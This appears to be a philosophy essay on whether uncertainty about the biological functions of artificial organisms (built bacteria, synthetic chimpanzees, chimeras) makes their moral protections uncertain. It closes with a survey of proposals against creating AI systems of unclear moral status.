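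She is sure that a wild bacterium has functions, and her P(M) for it is 0.08. This is a problem for the argument from uncertain function, which concludes that people are especially likely to underestimate what artificial organisms are owed. If she treats both bacteria as unprotected, she has an 8% chance of being wrong about the wild one and a 5% chance of being wrong about the built one. Anyone who treats both as unprotected will also be more likely to be wrong about the wild one if they think that functions make interests more likely, that interests make protections more likely, and that the built organism is less likely to have functions.

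Other people will start from different numbers. The table compares hers with those of a biocentrist who thinks that a bacterium's interests come almost entirely from its functions and that those interests very probably matter. The last row is about a built chimpanzee that can suffer.

| Case | Interests, if it has functions | Interests, if it has none | Protections, if it has interests | P(M) when P(F) = 0 | P(M) when P(F) = 0.5 | P(M) when P(F) = 1 |
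|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium, judged by the doubter | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Bacterium, judged by the biocentrist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Sentient artificial chimpanzee | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For this biocentrist, most of the doubt about function becomes doubt about protections. But many biocentrists think being alive is enough to give a thing interests. They would put the first two numbers close to 1, so hardly any doubt about function would pass to protections.

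The chimpanzee has an interest in not suffering whether or not it has functions, so the first bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. If its keeper changes her mind about its functions, P(M) stays the same. The 0.95 allows her some doubt about whether it has protections, but that doubt must be about whether an animal's suffering matters morally, and she could have the same doubt about a wild chimpanzee.

### Being sure of an animal's interests without knowing what they are

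The zero in the chimpanzee's case applies only to whether it has interests at all. Douglas and colleagues write that uncertainty about an artificial organism's function makes it uncertain "what" interests it has, and in turn what moral protections, "if any", it has. Someone can be certain that an animal has interests without knowing what is in its interest.

Suppose a vet finds that a built animal of a new design has a body temperature of 41°C, although it eats and plays normally. If this is a fever, the animal probably has an interest in being cooled. If its body is supposed to run hot, cooling it would slow its digestion and leave it worse off. Let S be the claim that 41°C is a malfunction and C the claim that the animal has an interest in being cooled. If P(S) is 0.5, P(C | S) is 0.9 and P(C | not S) is 0.1, then P(C) is 0.5. The difference between the two conditional probabilities is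 0.8, so most of the vet's doubt about function becomes doubt about what she should do for the animal, even though she has no doubt that it has interests.

She may be able to narrow that bracket by examining the animal. If a blood test shows that the heat is destroying its kidneys, she has a good reason to cool it, even if the designer wanted it to run hot. If months of tests show no damage and the animal does worse whenever she cools it, she has a good reason to leave it alone. In both cases she has learned what the heat does to the animal, so it matters much less whether the heat counts as a malfunction. The doubt is hardest to remove when theories disagree about what counts as damage, as they do about whether sterility is bad for an organism.

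Douglas and colleagues worry about people underestimating an organism's protections, but people can also overestimate them. A vet can do too little for an animal by leaving its fever untreated, or can cool a healthy animal, which protects an interest it does not have and harms one it does. Douglas and colleagues' own cases of xenophobia and the brain-dead man are about too much protection. Protecting an interest that does not exist can also harm someone else. For example, if the technician stops a drug-delivery cell from dissolving, a patient goes without the drug.

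### Doubt about theories and doubt about facts

The vet may be unsure what the heat is doing to the animal, or unsure which theory of function to apply. Koplin and Wilkinson (2019), in *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras*, draw a similar distinction between two kinds of doubt about moral status. They discuss a technique for growing human organs inside pigs. Scientists would disable the genes a pig embryo needs to grow a particular organ, such as a kidney, then inject human stem cells, which would grow a human kidney in place of the missing one. Some of the human cells might end up in the pig's brain, and people worry that the animal could develop a more human-like mind.

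Koplin and Wilkinson call the moral status of such an animal "doubly uncertain". Philosophers disagree about which mental capacities give a being moral status, and scientists would find it hard to tell which capacities the animal has. Sandin (2019), in *Commentary on Koplin and Wilkinson*, distinguishes between being unsure whether some property X confers moral status and being sure that it does but unsure whether a particular being has X.

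Ordinary pigs raise both kinds of doubt. In one experiment, researchers showed a small pig where to find food and then let it forage with a larger pig. After several sessions, the larger pig usually followed the small one to the food and pushed it aside. The small pig then began to wait until the larger one was far away, out of sight or busy. Each pig may have been tracking what the other knew, or they may have learned a simpler rule. Koplin and Wilkinson warn against reading a human-like mind into such behaviour, and against the opposite mistake, which the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial".

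Knowing what the pigs were thinking would not settle what they are owed. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun holds that full moral status requires a kind of self-consciousness that depends on human language, which would exclude pigs. If the capacity to feel is enough, pigs almost certainly qualify. Koplin and Wilkinson conclude that it is inconsistent to worry about farming the chimeras for organs while seeing nothing wrong with farming ordinary pigs for meat. They also suggest that people may overestimate the chimeras' moral status because they are partly human, and underestimate that of ordinary pigs because they are not.

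Doubt about function divides in the same way. Suppose the technician knows every molecule in a newly built cell of original design, but can't decide between the selected-effect account and the organisational account. The cell has functions on the organisational account but not on the selected-effect account. If she gives each account a probability of 0.5, P(F) is 0.5, and no experiment on the cell will change it. Doubt about which account is right affects P(F) only where the accounts disagree, so P(F) is 1 for a wild bacterium, which has functions on both.

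She might decide that both accounts are right and that "function" has two meanings. Then she has no doubt about the cell's functions, because it clearly has them in the organisational sense and lacks them in the selected-effect sense. But if she thinks that interests come only from functions, she still has to decide which kind of function they come from. If she thinks the two are equally likely, P(I) is still 0.5. She is no closer to knowing what she owes the cell, because her doubt has moved from whether it has functions to whether its functions give it interests.

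People's interests may also influence the numbers they choose. Koplin and Wilkinson describe a study in which students sampled beef jerky or cashews, then answered questions about animals for what seemed to be an unrelated project. Those who had eaten jerky were more inclined to deny that food animals deserve moral consideration. A company that sells a drug made by a built organism could be similarly biased when it estimates how likely the organism is to have protections.

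A low probability can still be too high to ignore. Koplin and Wilkinson imagine a future in which doctors grow kidneys in pigs that have no human brain cells. In X% of cases the method fails, and the doctors use a human fetus instead, killing the baby a few minutes after birth. Most people would presumably accept this only if X were very low, and some would insist on zero. A 0.05 probability that the bacterium has protections would be alarming if those protections might be as strong as a baby's, but less so if they would be very weak. P(M) doesn't measure how strong the protections would be, so a 5% chance of having protections is not the same as certainly having protections that are 5% as strong.

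### Genes that nobody can explain

The makers of the minimal bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 wanted a cell simple enough for biologists to work out what every gene does. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang et al., 2016) sorts its 473 genes by how sure the researchers were of each one's function. They were nearly certain about 232 and less certain about another 92. For 84 they could identify only a general type, such as a protein that carries an unknown substance across the membrane. They had no idea what the remaining 65 did. These last two groups make up the 149 unexplained genes, about 31% of the total.

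Biologists have since explained some of these genes. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) looked for missing functions as an engineer would and proposed functions for a significant number of the genes. A decade after the cell's makers described it, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) report in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that the functions of about 15% of the genes are still unknown.

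The fall from 31% to 15% makes progress look faster than it was, because the 149 included the 84 genes whose general type was already known. The closest figure from 2016 to the 56 proteins that still had no informative description after Danchin and Fang's work is the 65 completely unknown genes. Mushegian and colleagues compared the 56 proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins and found leads for 16, including one that resembles proteins that carry sugars into cells. The other 40 have no leads, and biologists still have to test the 16 in experiments.

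For some of these genes, it is unclear whether the protein has any function. Several of the proteins resemble toxins or other weapons that bacteria use against invaders, although the minimal cell lives in a rich medium with no parasites. Some also seem to be broken versions of enzymes. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that a few of the genes may look essential only because disrupting them interferes with neighbouring genes. If so, the protein itself might do nothing for the cell, in which case it would have no function on the organisational account.

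Laboratory work can reduce this doubt, unlike doubt about which theory of function is right. The doubt about genes also has little effect on P(F), because biologists know what hundreds of the cell's other genes do. It matters mainly when we ask what is good or bad for the cell, such as whether damaging one unexplained gene would harm it.

Even then, biologists can often tell that a gene matters without knowing what it does. Hutchison and colleagues disrupted the 2010 bacterium's genes at random and grew the altered cells for more than 40 generations. Cells missing certain genes survived at first but mostly disappeared because they grew more slowly than the others. Similarly, if the technician damages an unexplained gene and her cell stops growing, she has good evidence that she has harmed the cell, assuming it can be harmed. Knowing the gene's function would help her more if the damage had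 no visible effect in the flask.

### When there is no fact to know

Some doubts may remain even with a complete record of every molecule, because there is no fact to discover. If a machine gradually takes over maintaining a built cell, there may be a stage at which there is no fact about whether the cell still maintains itself. On the organisational account, there would then be no fact about whether its parts have functions.

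Probability describes this situation badly. Under the rules set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology*, any logical truth has a probability of 1, and the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true add up to the probability that one or the other is true. "The cell has functions or it doesn't" is a logical truth, so P(F) and P(not F) must add up to 1. If the technician sets both at 0.5, she treats the cell like a coin under a cup, which is either heads or tails even though she can't see it. But she thinks there is nothing to discover about whether the cell has functions. She might want to give both claims a low probability, but she can't because the two must add up to 1.

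She could instead consider three possibilities, that the cell definitely has functions, that it definitely lacks them, and that there is no fact either way. Suppose she assigns these probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and keeps the earlier values for P(I | F) and P(I | not F). The two definite cases then contribute 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4 to P(I). She has no obvious way to estimate how likely the cell is to have interests if there is no fact about its functions. P(I) is 0.4 if she assumes that such a cell has no interests, and 0.6 if she assumes that it does. With P(M | I) still at 0.1, P(M) is between 0.04 and 0.06.

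More evidence might convince her that the cell definitely has functions or definitely lacks them. But if she became sure that there was no fact either way, she would have to choose how to treat the cell. The choice hardly matters for a bacterium whose interests probably have no moral weight. It would matter much more for the animals that Birch thinks may be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, since they could be owed strong protections.

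Not everyone will accept that such gaps exist. One could hold that the cell stops maintaining itself at an exact point, although nobody can ever find it. The technician's doubt would then be ordinary ignorance, and ordinary probabilities would describe it well enough.

### If function affects protections directly

The formula with two brackets depends on functions mattering to protections only through interests. Suppose someone thinks that the suffering of a built chimpanzee counts for certain if the animal has functions like those of a wild one, but is only 60% sure that it counts otherwise. She is certain that it has interests either way. With P(F) at 0.5, P(M) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If she learned that it had such functions, P(M) would rise to 1. The two-bracket formula wrongly predicts no change, because its first bracket is zero. We would have to compare protections with and without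 functions directly:

change in P(M) = change in P(F) × [P(M | F) − P(M | not F)]

This shows how much doubt passes in total, both directly and through interests, but not which route it takes.

Doubt about how an organism should work can pass directly to its moral protections. For example, if a baby who will never be conscious has moral protections because of what is normal for her species, doubt about what is normal for her makes those protections doubtful, even if everyone agrees what her interests are.

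We can test whether we believe in a direct route from functions to protections by imagining two beings with exactly the same interests, only one of which has functions, and asking whether we owe them the same. The swamp person and the friend she resembles are nearly such a pair if functions come from natural selection. If we agree with Douglas and colleagues that her origin makes no difference to how people should treat her, we have good reason to deny that selected functions directly affect a person's protections.

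## Whether the doubt counts against creating the organism

A technician who is unsure what she would owe an organism she built can avoid any risk of wronging it by not building it. Whether her doubt gives her a reason not to build it depends on how likely people are to mistreat it and what they would gain by having it.

### From doubt to mistreatment

Suppose two scientists each build a chimpanzee from scratch. One sends hers to a sanctuary, and the other infects his with hepatitis to test a drug. If nobody knows how a built chimpanzee should function, people have the same doubt about both animals, but the infected one is much more likely to be treated wrongly.

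The risk of wronging an animal is the chance that it has some protection, multiplied by the chance that people would violate that protection if it did. Say there is a 50% chance that each chimpanzee is owed a certain kind of care. If the sanctuary would fail to provide it 10% of the time, the risk is 5% (0.5 × 0.1). If the laboratory would fail 80% of the time, the risk is 40%.

Suppose everyone becomes certain that the animals are owed this care, but the laboratory carries on as before. The risk then rises to 0.8, so the doubt is to blame for mistreatment only if people would behave better without it. Douglas and colleagues worry that people will underestimate what an artificial organism is owed, which is plausible where those people profit from doing so. But doubt can also make people careful, and a keeper who knows she may be missing something might check on an animal more often.

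The scientist with the infected chimpanzee might reply that it has nothing to complain about, since he would never have built it except to experiment on it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, discuss a similar defence of eating meat. A steer grazes happily but exists only because a rancher plans to kill it, so perhaps the rancher does it no wrong. They are unsure whether this defence works for the steer, but reject it for a machine with human intelligence and feelings.

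Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the machine to a child whose parents, Ana and Vijay, kill him painlessly when he turns nine because they would rather spend the money on a boat. He had eight happy years, and his parents would not have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but this obviously does not excuse killing him. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that people who create a being like us owe it more than they owe a stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and often for what it is like.

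If creators also have special duties to less intelligent animals that can suffer, someone who builds a chimpanzee takes on duties that nobody has to a wild one. Those duties give her a reason not to build it unless she can fulfil them. But this reason comes from what she would owe the animal, and it would be even stronger if she were certain what she would owe.

### Embryos, patients and pigs

Douglas and colleagues' example of human embryos shows that other reasons can outweigh the risk of wrongful treatment. A couple who want a child have a strong reason to create an embryo, and they usually intend to look after the child. The example gives much less support to creating an embryo for a trivial purpose. Similarly, a laboratory has a better case for building a microbe that makes a scarce medicine than for building a glow-in-the-dark animal to sell as a toy.

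Douglas and colleagues also mention foetuses, newborn babies and comatose patients. These examples show how doubt about protections could lead to mistreatment, but not how uncertain function could create that doubt. An embryo and a comatose patient have ordinary human ancestors, so we can tell from Evolutionary Teleology how their organs ought to work. People disagree about what they are owed because they disagree about whether consciousness, species or the potential to become a person matters morally.

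Only the example of farm animals connects doubt about function to mistreatment, and it is still conjecture that farmers are harsh partly because people tie a pig's function to human interests. Psychologists could test this by describing the same injured pig to two groups of people, telling one group that farmers bred its ancestors for meat and the other that its ancestors were wild. If the conjecture is right, the first group should think the injury matters less.

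Everyday examples don't clearly show that unclear function affects how people treat an animal. People bred sheepdogs to work for them, yet many owners treat their dogs as members of the family. We didn't give wild rats any of their functions, and we poison them in large numbers. How people treat an animal seems to depend a lot on whether they like it, eat it or consider it a pest. Unclear function might still make some difference, but we would need evidence to say how much.

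### Modified and mixed organisms

Douglas and colleagues ask whether creating artificial life is morally significant in a narrow sense. It is significant in this sense only if something counts against creating artificial organisms, or weakens the reasons for creating them, and does not apply with equal force to deriving similar organisms from existing life. "Similar" organisms are alike in everything except their origins.

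They object that uncertain function fails this last requirement. Suppose an engineer adds a gene to a salmon embryo so that the fish keeps growing through the winter. Natural selection shaped the salmon's ancestors, but the final change was deliberate. The same is true of chimeras, which combine cells from different species. We can't straightforwardly use Evolutionary Teleology to determine how either should function, and Douglas and colleagues consider three ways to address this problem.

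One option is to treat the salmon like an artefact, which functions well if it does what its designers and users want. On this view, a salmon that grows so fast that its jaw becomes deformed and it struggles to feed is still functioning well if it reaches market weight on time. This is as hard to believe as the claim that a chimpanzee with pneumonia is functioning well because its maker wanted it to catch human diseases.

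Another option is to judge the organism by the standard of its most recent ancestor that evolved without human interference. Growing in winter would then not count as good functioning, even if it made the salmon healthier, and neither would protection from a new virus by an added gene. It may also be unclear which ancestor to use, since a pig with a human kidney, for example, has both pig and human ancestry. For a lapdog, we would have to go back to an animal much like a wolf, and conclude that the dog is functioning badly because it can't hunt.

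The remaining option is to combine the two standards, judging the salmon's heart by what selection favoured and its growth by what the engineer intended. But if the fish grows too big for its heart, it will be dying even though the heart pumps as well as any wild salmon's and the growth is exactly what the engineer wanted. A mixed standard needs a rule for such conflicts, and Douglas and colleagues do not propose one.

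They conclude that if evolution determines how natural organisms should function, the functional status of genetically modified organisms is uncertain too. They think the same doubt probably applies equally to every organism that isn't wholly a product of undirected evolution, including dairy cows and wheat.

"Equally" is too strong. The modified salmon's heart, gills and liver all have selected effects, so most of the doubt is about its growth. If someone built an exact copy of this salmon from simple chemicals, Evolutionary Teleology would leave us in doubt about every organ. The two fish differ only in their origins, which is the comparison that the definition of moral significance requires. A defender of the argument could therefore say that uncertain function counts more heavily against creating artificial life.

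But this gives her only a difference of degree. An engineer could keep replacing parts of the salmon's genome until hardly any of its traits had a history of selection. Its descendants would still be derived organisms, but they would raise almost as much doubt as an animal built from chemicals. This version of the argument therefore depends on how much of the organism lacks a history of selection, rather than on whether someone made it from non-living materials.

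Even if the doubt were the same for both kinds of organism, it could still be a reason not to create either. Someone who opposes a new road because of the noise doesn't have to change her mind when she learns that the old roads are noisy too, and she may decide there were already too many roads. Similarly, someone who accepts the other premises can extend the argument to modified salmon, chimeras and perhaps most farm animals. She would have to give up the claim that artificial life is a special case, but she could still hold that uncertain protections count against creating an organism.

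Whether she should welcome this extension depends on the organism. Hardly anyone will accept that farmers must justify growing wheat because its function is unclear, so for plants, the extension is another reason to reject one of the premises. It is easier to accept for animals, since many people already worry about breeding chickens that grow too heavy to walk comfortably. But they worry because the birds suffer, and would still worry if philosophers agreed on the function of a chicken's legs.

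### Conditions on creating

Driving illustrates Christiansen's idea that creating artificial life may be acceptable only on certain conditions. Most of us think that people may drive if they have learned how and are sober. We don't think there is a standing reason against driving that each journey has to outweigh. If creating artificial organisms came with special conditions like these, it would be morally different from breeding, even if nothing counted against it once the conditions were met.

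The argument from uncertain function suggests some possible conditions for creating the organism. A laboratory might have to show that it can find out what helps and harms the organism, by studying how it responds to heat, hunger or injury. It might have to choose a use that would still be defensible if the organism turned out to have strong protections. It might also have to start with a few individuals instead of thousands, and somebody might have to take responsibility for looking after them after the experiment. These conditions would be demanding for a chimpanzee but trivial for a bacterium, unless one agrees with Paul Taylor that a bacterium's worth is equal to ours.

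Another condition could be preventing the organism from escaping, because Ancillotti worries about its effect on ecosystems. He points out that species that evolved alongside others usually live among them without causing havoc, whereas a newly built organism has no such record. He therefore thinks we should consider its place in the wider environment as well as its individual capacities.

Discussing the charge that scientists are "playing God", Douglas and colleagues answer a similar worry by arguing that the danger an organism poses depends on what it does, not on where it came from. A modified descendant of the anthrax bacterium is far more dangerous than an artificial version of a harmless microbe that ferments milk. They also doubt that very unfamiliar organisms are especially dangerous. Predators and parasites usually need specialised adaptations, which evolve through long contact with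 their victims, and a radically new organism is unlikely to compete with existing ones for the same resources. So they tentatively suggest that such an organism might pose less risk than one that differs only slightly from a natural organism.

This is reassuring about new diseases, but less so about other kinds of damage. An organism that no existing species can digest might multiply unchecked without being adapted to attack anything. Ancillotti's point still holds if only an organism's properties matter, because its history can be evidence of those properties. We know roughly what a common soil bacterium does in soil because it has been there for a very long time. We would have to find out what a built one does through careful trials before releasing it.

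### Machines with unclear minds

The best-known proposal against creating beings of uncertain moral status is about artificial intelligence. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, call it the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle. Under this policy, developers would avoid creating an AI system if it is unclear whether the system would deserve as much moral consideration as a human being. Developers could still create systems that clearly do or clearly don't deserve it.

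Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that when a machine's moral status is unclear, both ways of treating it could be terrible. If we give such machines full moral consideration, we might let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing. If we don't, we might enslave and kill beings who matter as much as we do. They think it is reasonable to avoid building such machines, because nothing too awful is likely to happen if we never do. They call this policy a guideline that can have exceptions, and admit it could be quite restrictive.

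Their doubt is about which mental capacities give a being moral status and which machines would have them, not about biological functions. In their 2015 paper, they consider the suggestion that an AI system might have a different *telos*, or defining purpose, from a human being. They do not find it attractive to base moral status on this difference unless the two also differ psychologically or socially. On their view, a machine with a mind just like ours would therefore have a clear moral status even if nobody could say what it was for.

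The policy therefore supports only the last step of the argument from uncertain function. It would not rule out building a bacterium of original design, since a bacterium plainly lacks a humanlike mind. It also does not clearly apply to the artificial chimpanzee. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether to extend their policy to AI systems that might deserve the consideration we owe to other vertebrates, because what we owe those animals is already so unclear.

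McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that a rule against building uncertain cases doesn't help when people can't agree on which cases are uncertain. Some are confident that current language models are not conscious, while others think it is an open question.

McClelland proposes asking whether a machine has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, and not building it if it does. That question can be easier to answer than whether the machine is conscious. Sharks, for example, lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can be sure they don't experience colour even if we don't know whether they experience anything. McClelland admits that testing machines would be difficult, since a language model may have learned from its training data to respond as though things felt good or bad to it. His rule could also deprive people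 of useful technology if advanced AI turns out to need such states.

Applied to organisms, McClelland's test would give a different result from the argument about function, because it depends on whether the organism would have states that feel bad if anything does. Under the test, we could build a bacterium whose parts had no known functions, as long as it had no such states. The chimpanzee would have them, so we could not build it even if we knew exactly how it should function.

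Others doubt that people can still avoid creating unclear cases. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) argues that, given the economic forces behind AI, nobody can guarantee that such systems won't arise, so we need to ask how to treat them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good reasons to think some existing systems have wellbeing. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) finds that the overall evidence is against 2024 language models being conscious, but this doesn't settle the matter for later models. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), credible researchers disagree about whether current systems are conscious. If that disagreement is reasonable, developers may already have built the unclear cases that the policy was meant to avoid.

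Schwitzgebel still gives this advice, but also considers what to do if developers ignore it. *Debatable AI Persons* examines several ways to treat a system that might be a person, including giving it rights in proportion to the chance that it is one. If the chance is 15%, a rescuer would save seven such systems over one human being (7 × 0.15 = 1.05), but would save the human being over six. This approach would still badly oppress the systems if they are persons, and people would die for the sake of machines if they are not. He thinks it might be better to give the systems full rights in some areas and none in others, but would still prefer that nobody created them "unless it's truly necessary".

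Recent work often treats the policy as something to approach by degrees. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a precautionary ideal and warns against assuming that developers can move directly from systems that are clearly not conscious to ones that clearly are. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises the possibility of taxing the creation or use of AI systems in proportion to the uncertainty about their moral status. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* suggests further tests for systems that show enough signs of mattering morally, and licences that require developers to put some protections in place before release. Developers might then choose designs that show fewer of these signs, to avoid the trouble and expense.

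These measures resemble the conditions that Christiansen's view allows for, and governments could apply similar ones to built animals. A laboratory might need a licence for an animal whose needs nobody understood, but not for a close copy of a well-studied mouse. However, such rules can encourage people to hide signs of suffering instead of preventing it. To avoid needing a licence, a company could design an animal that never flinched, without making sure that it felt no pain.
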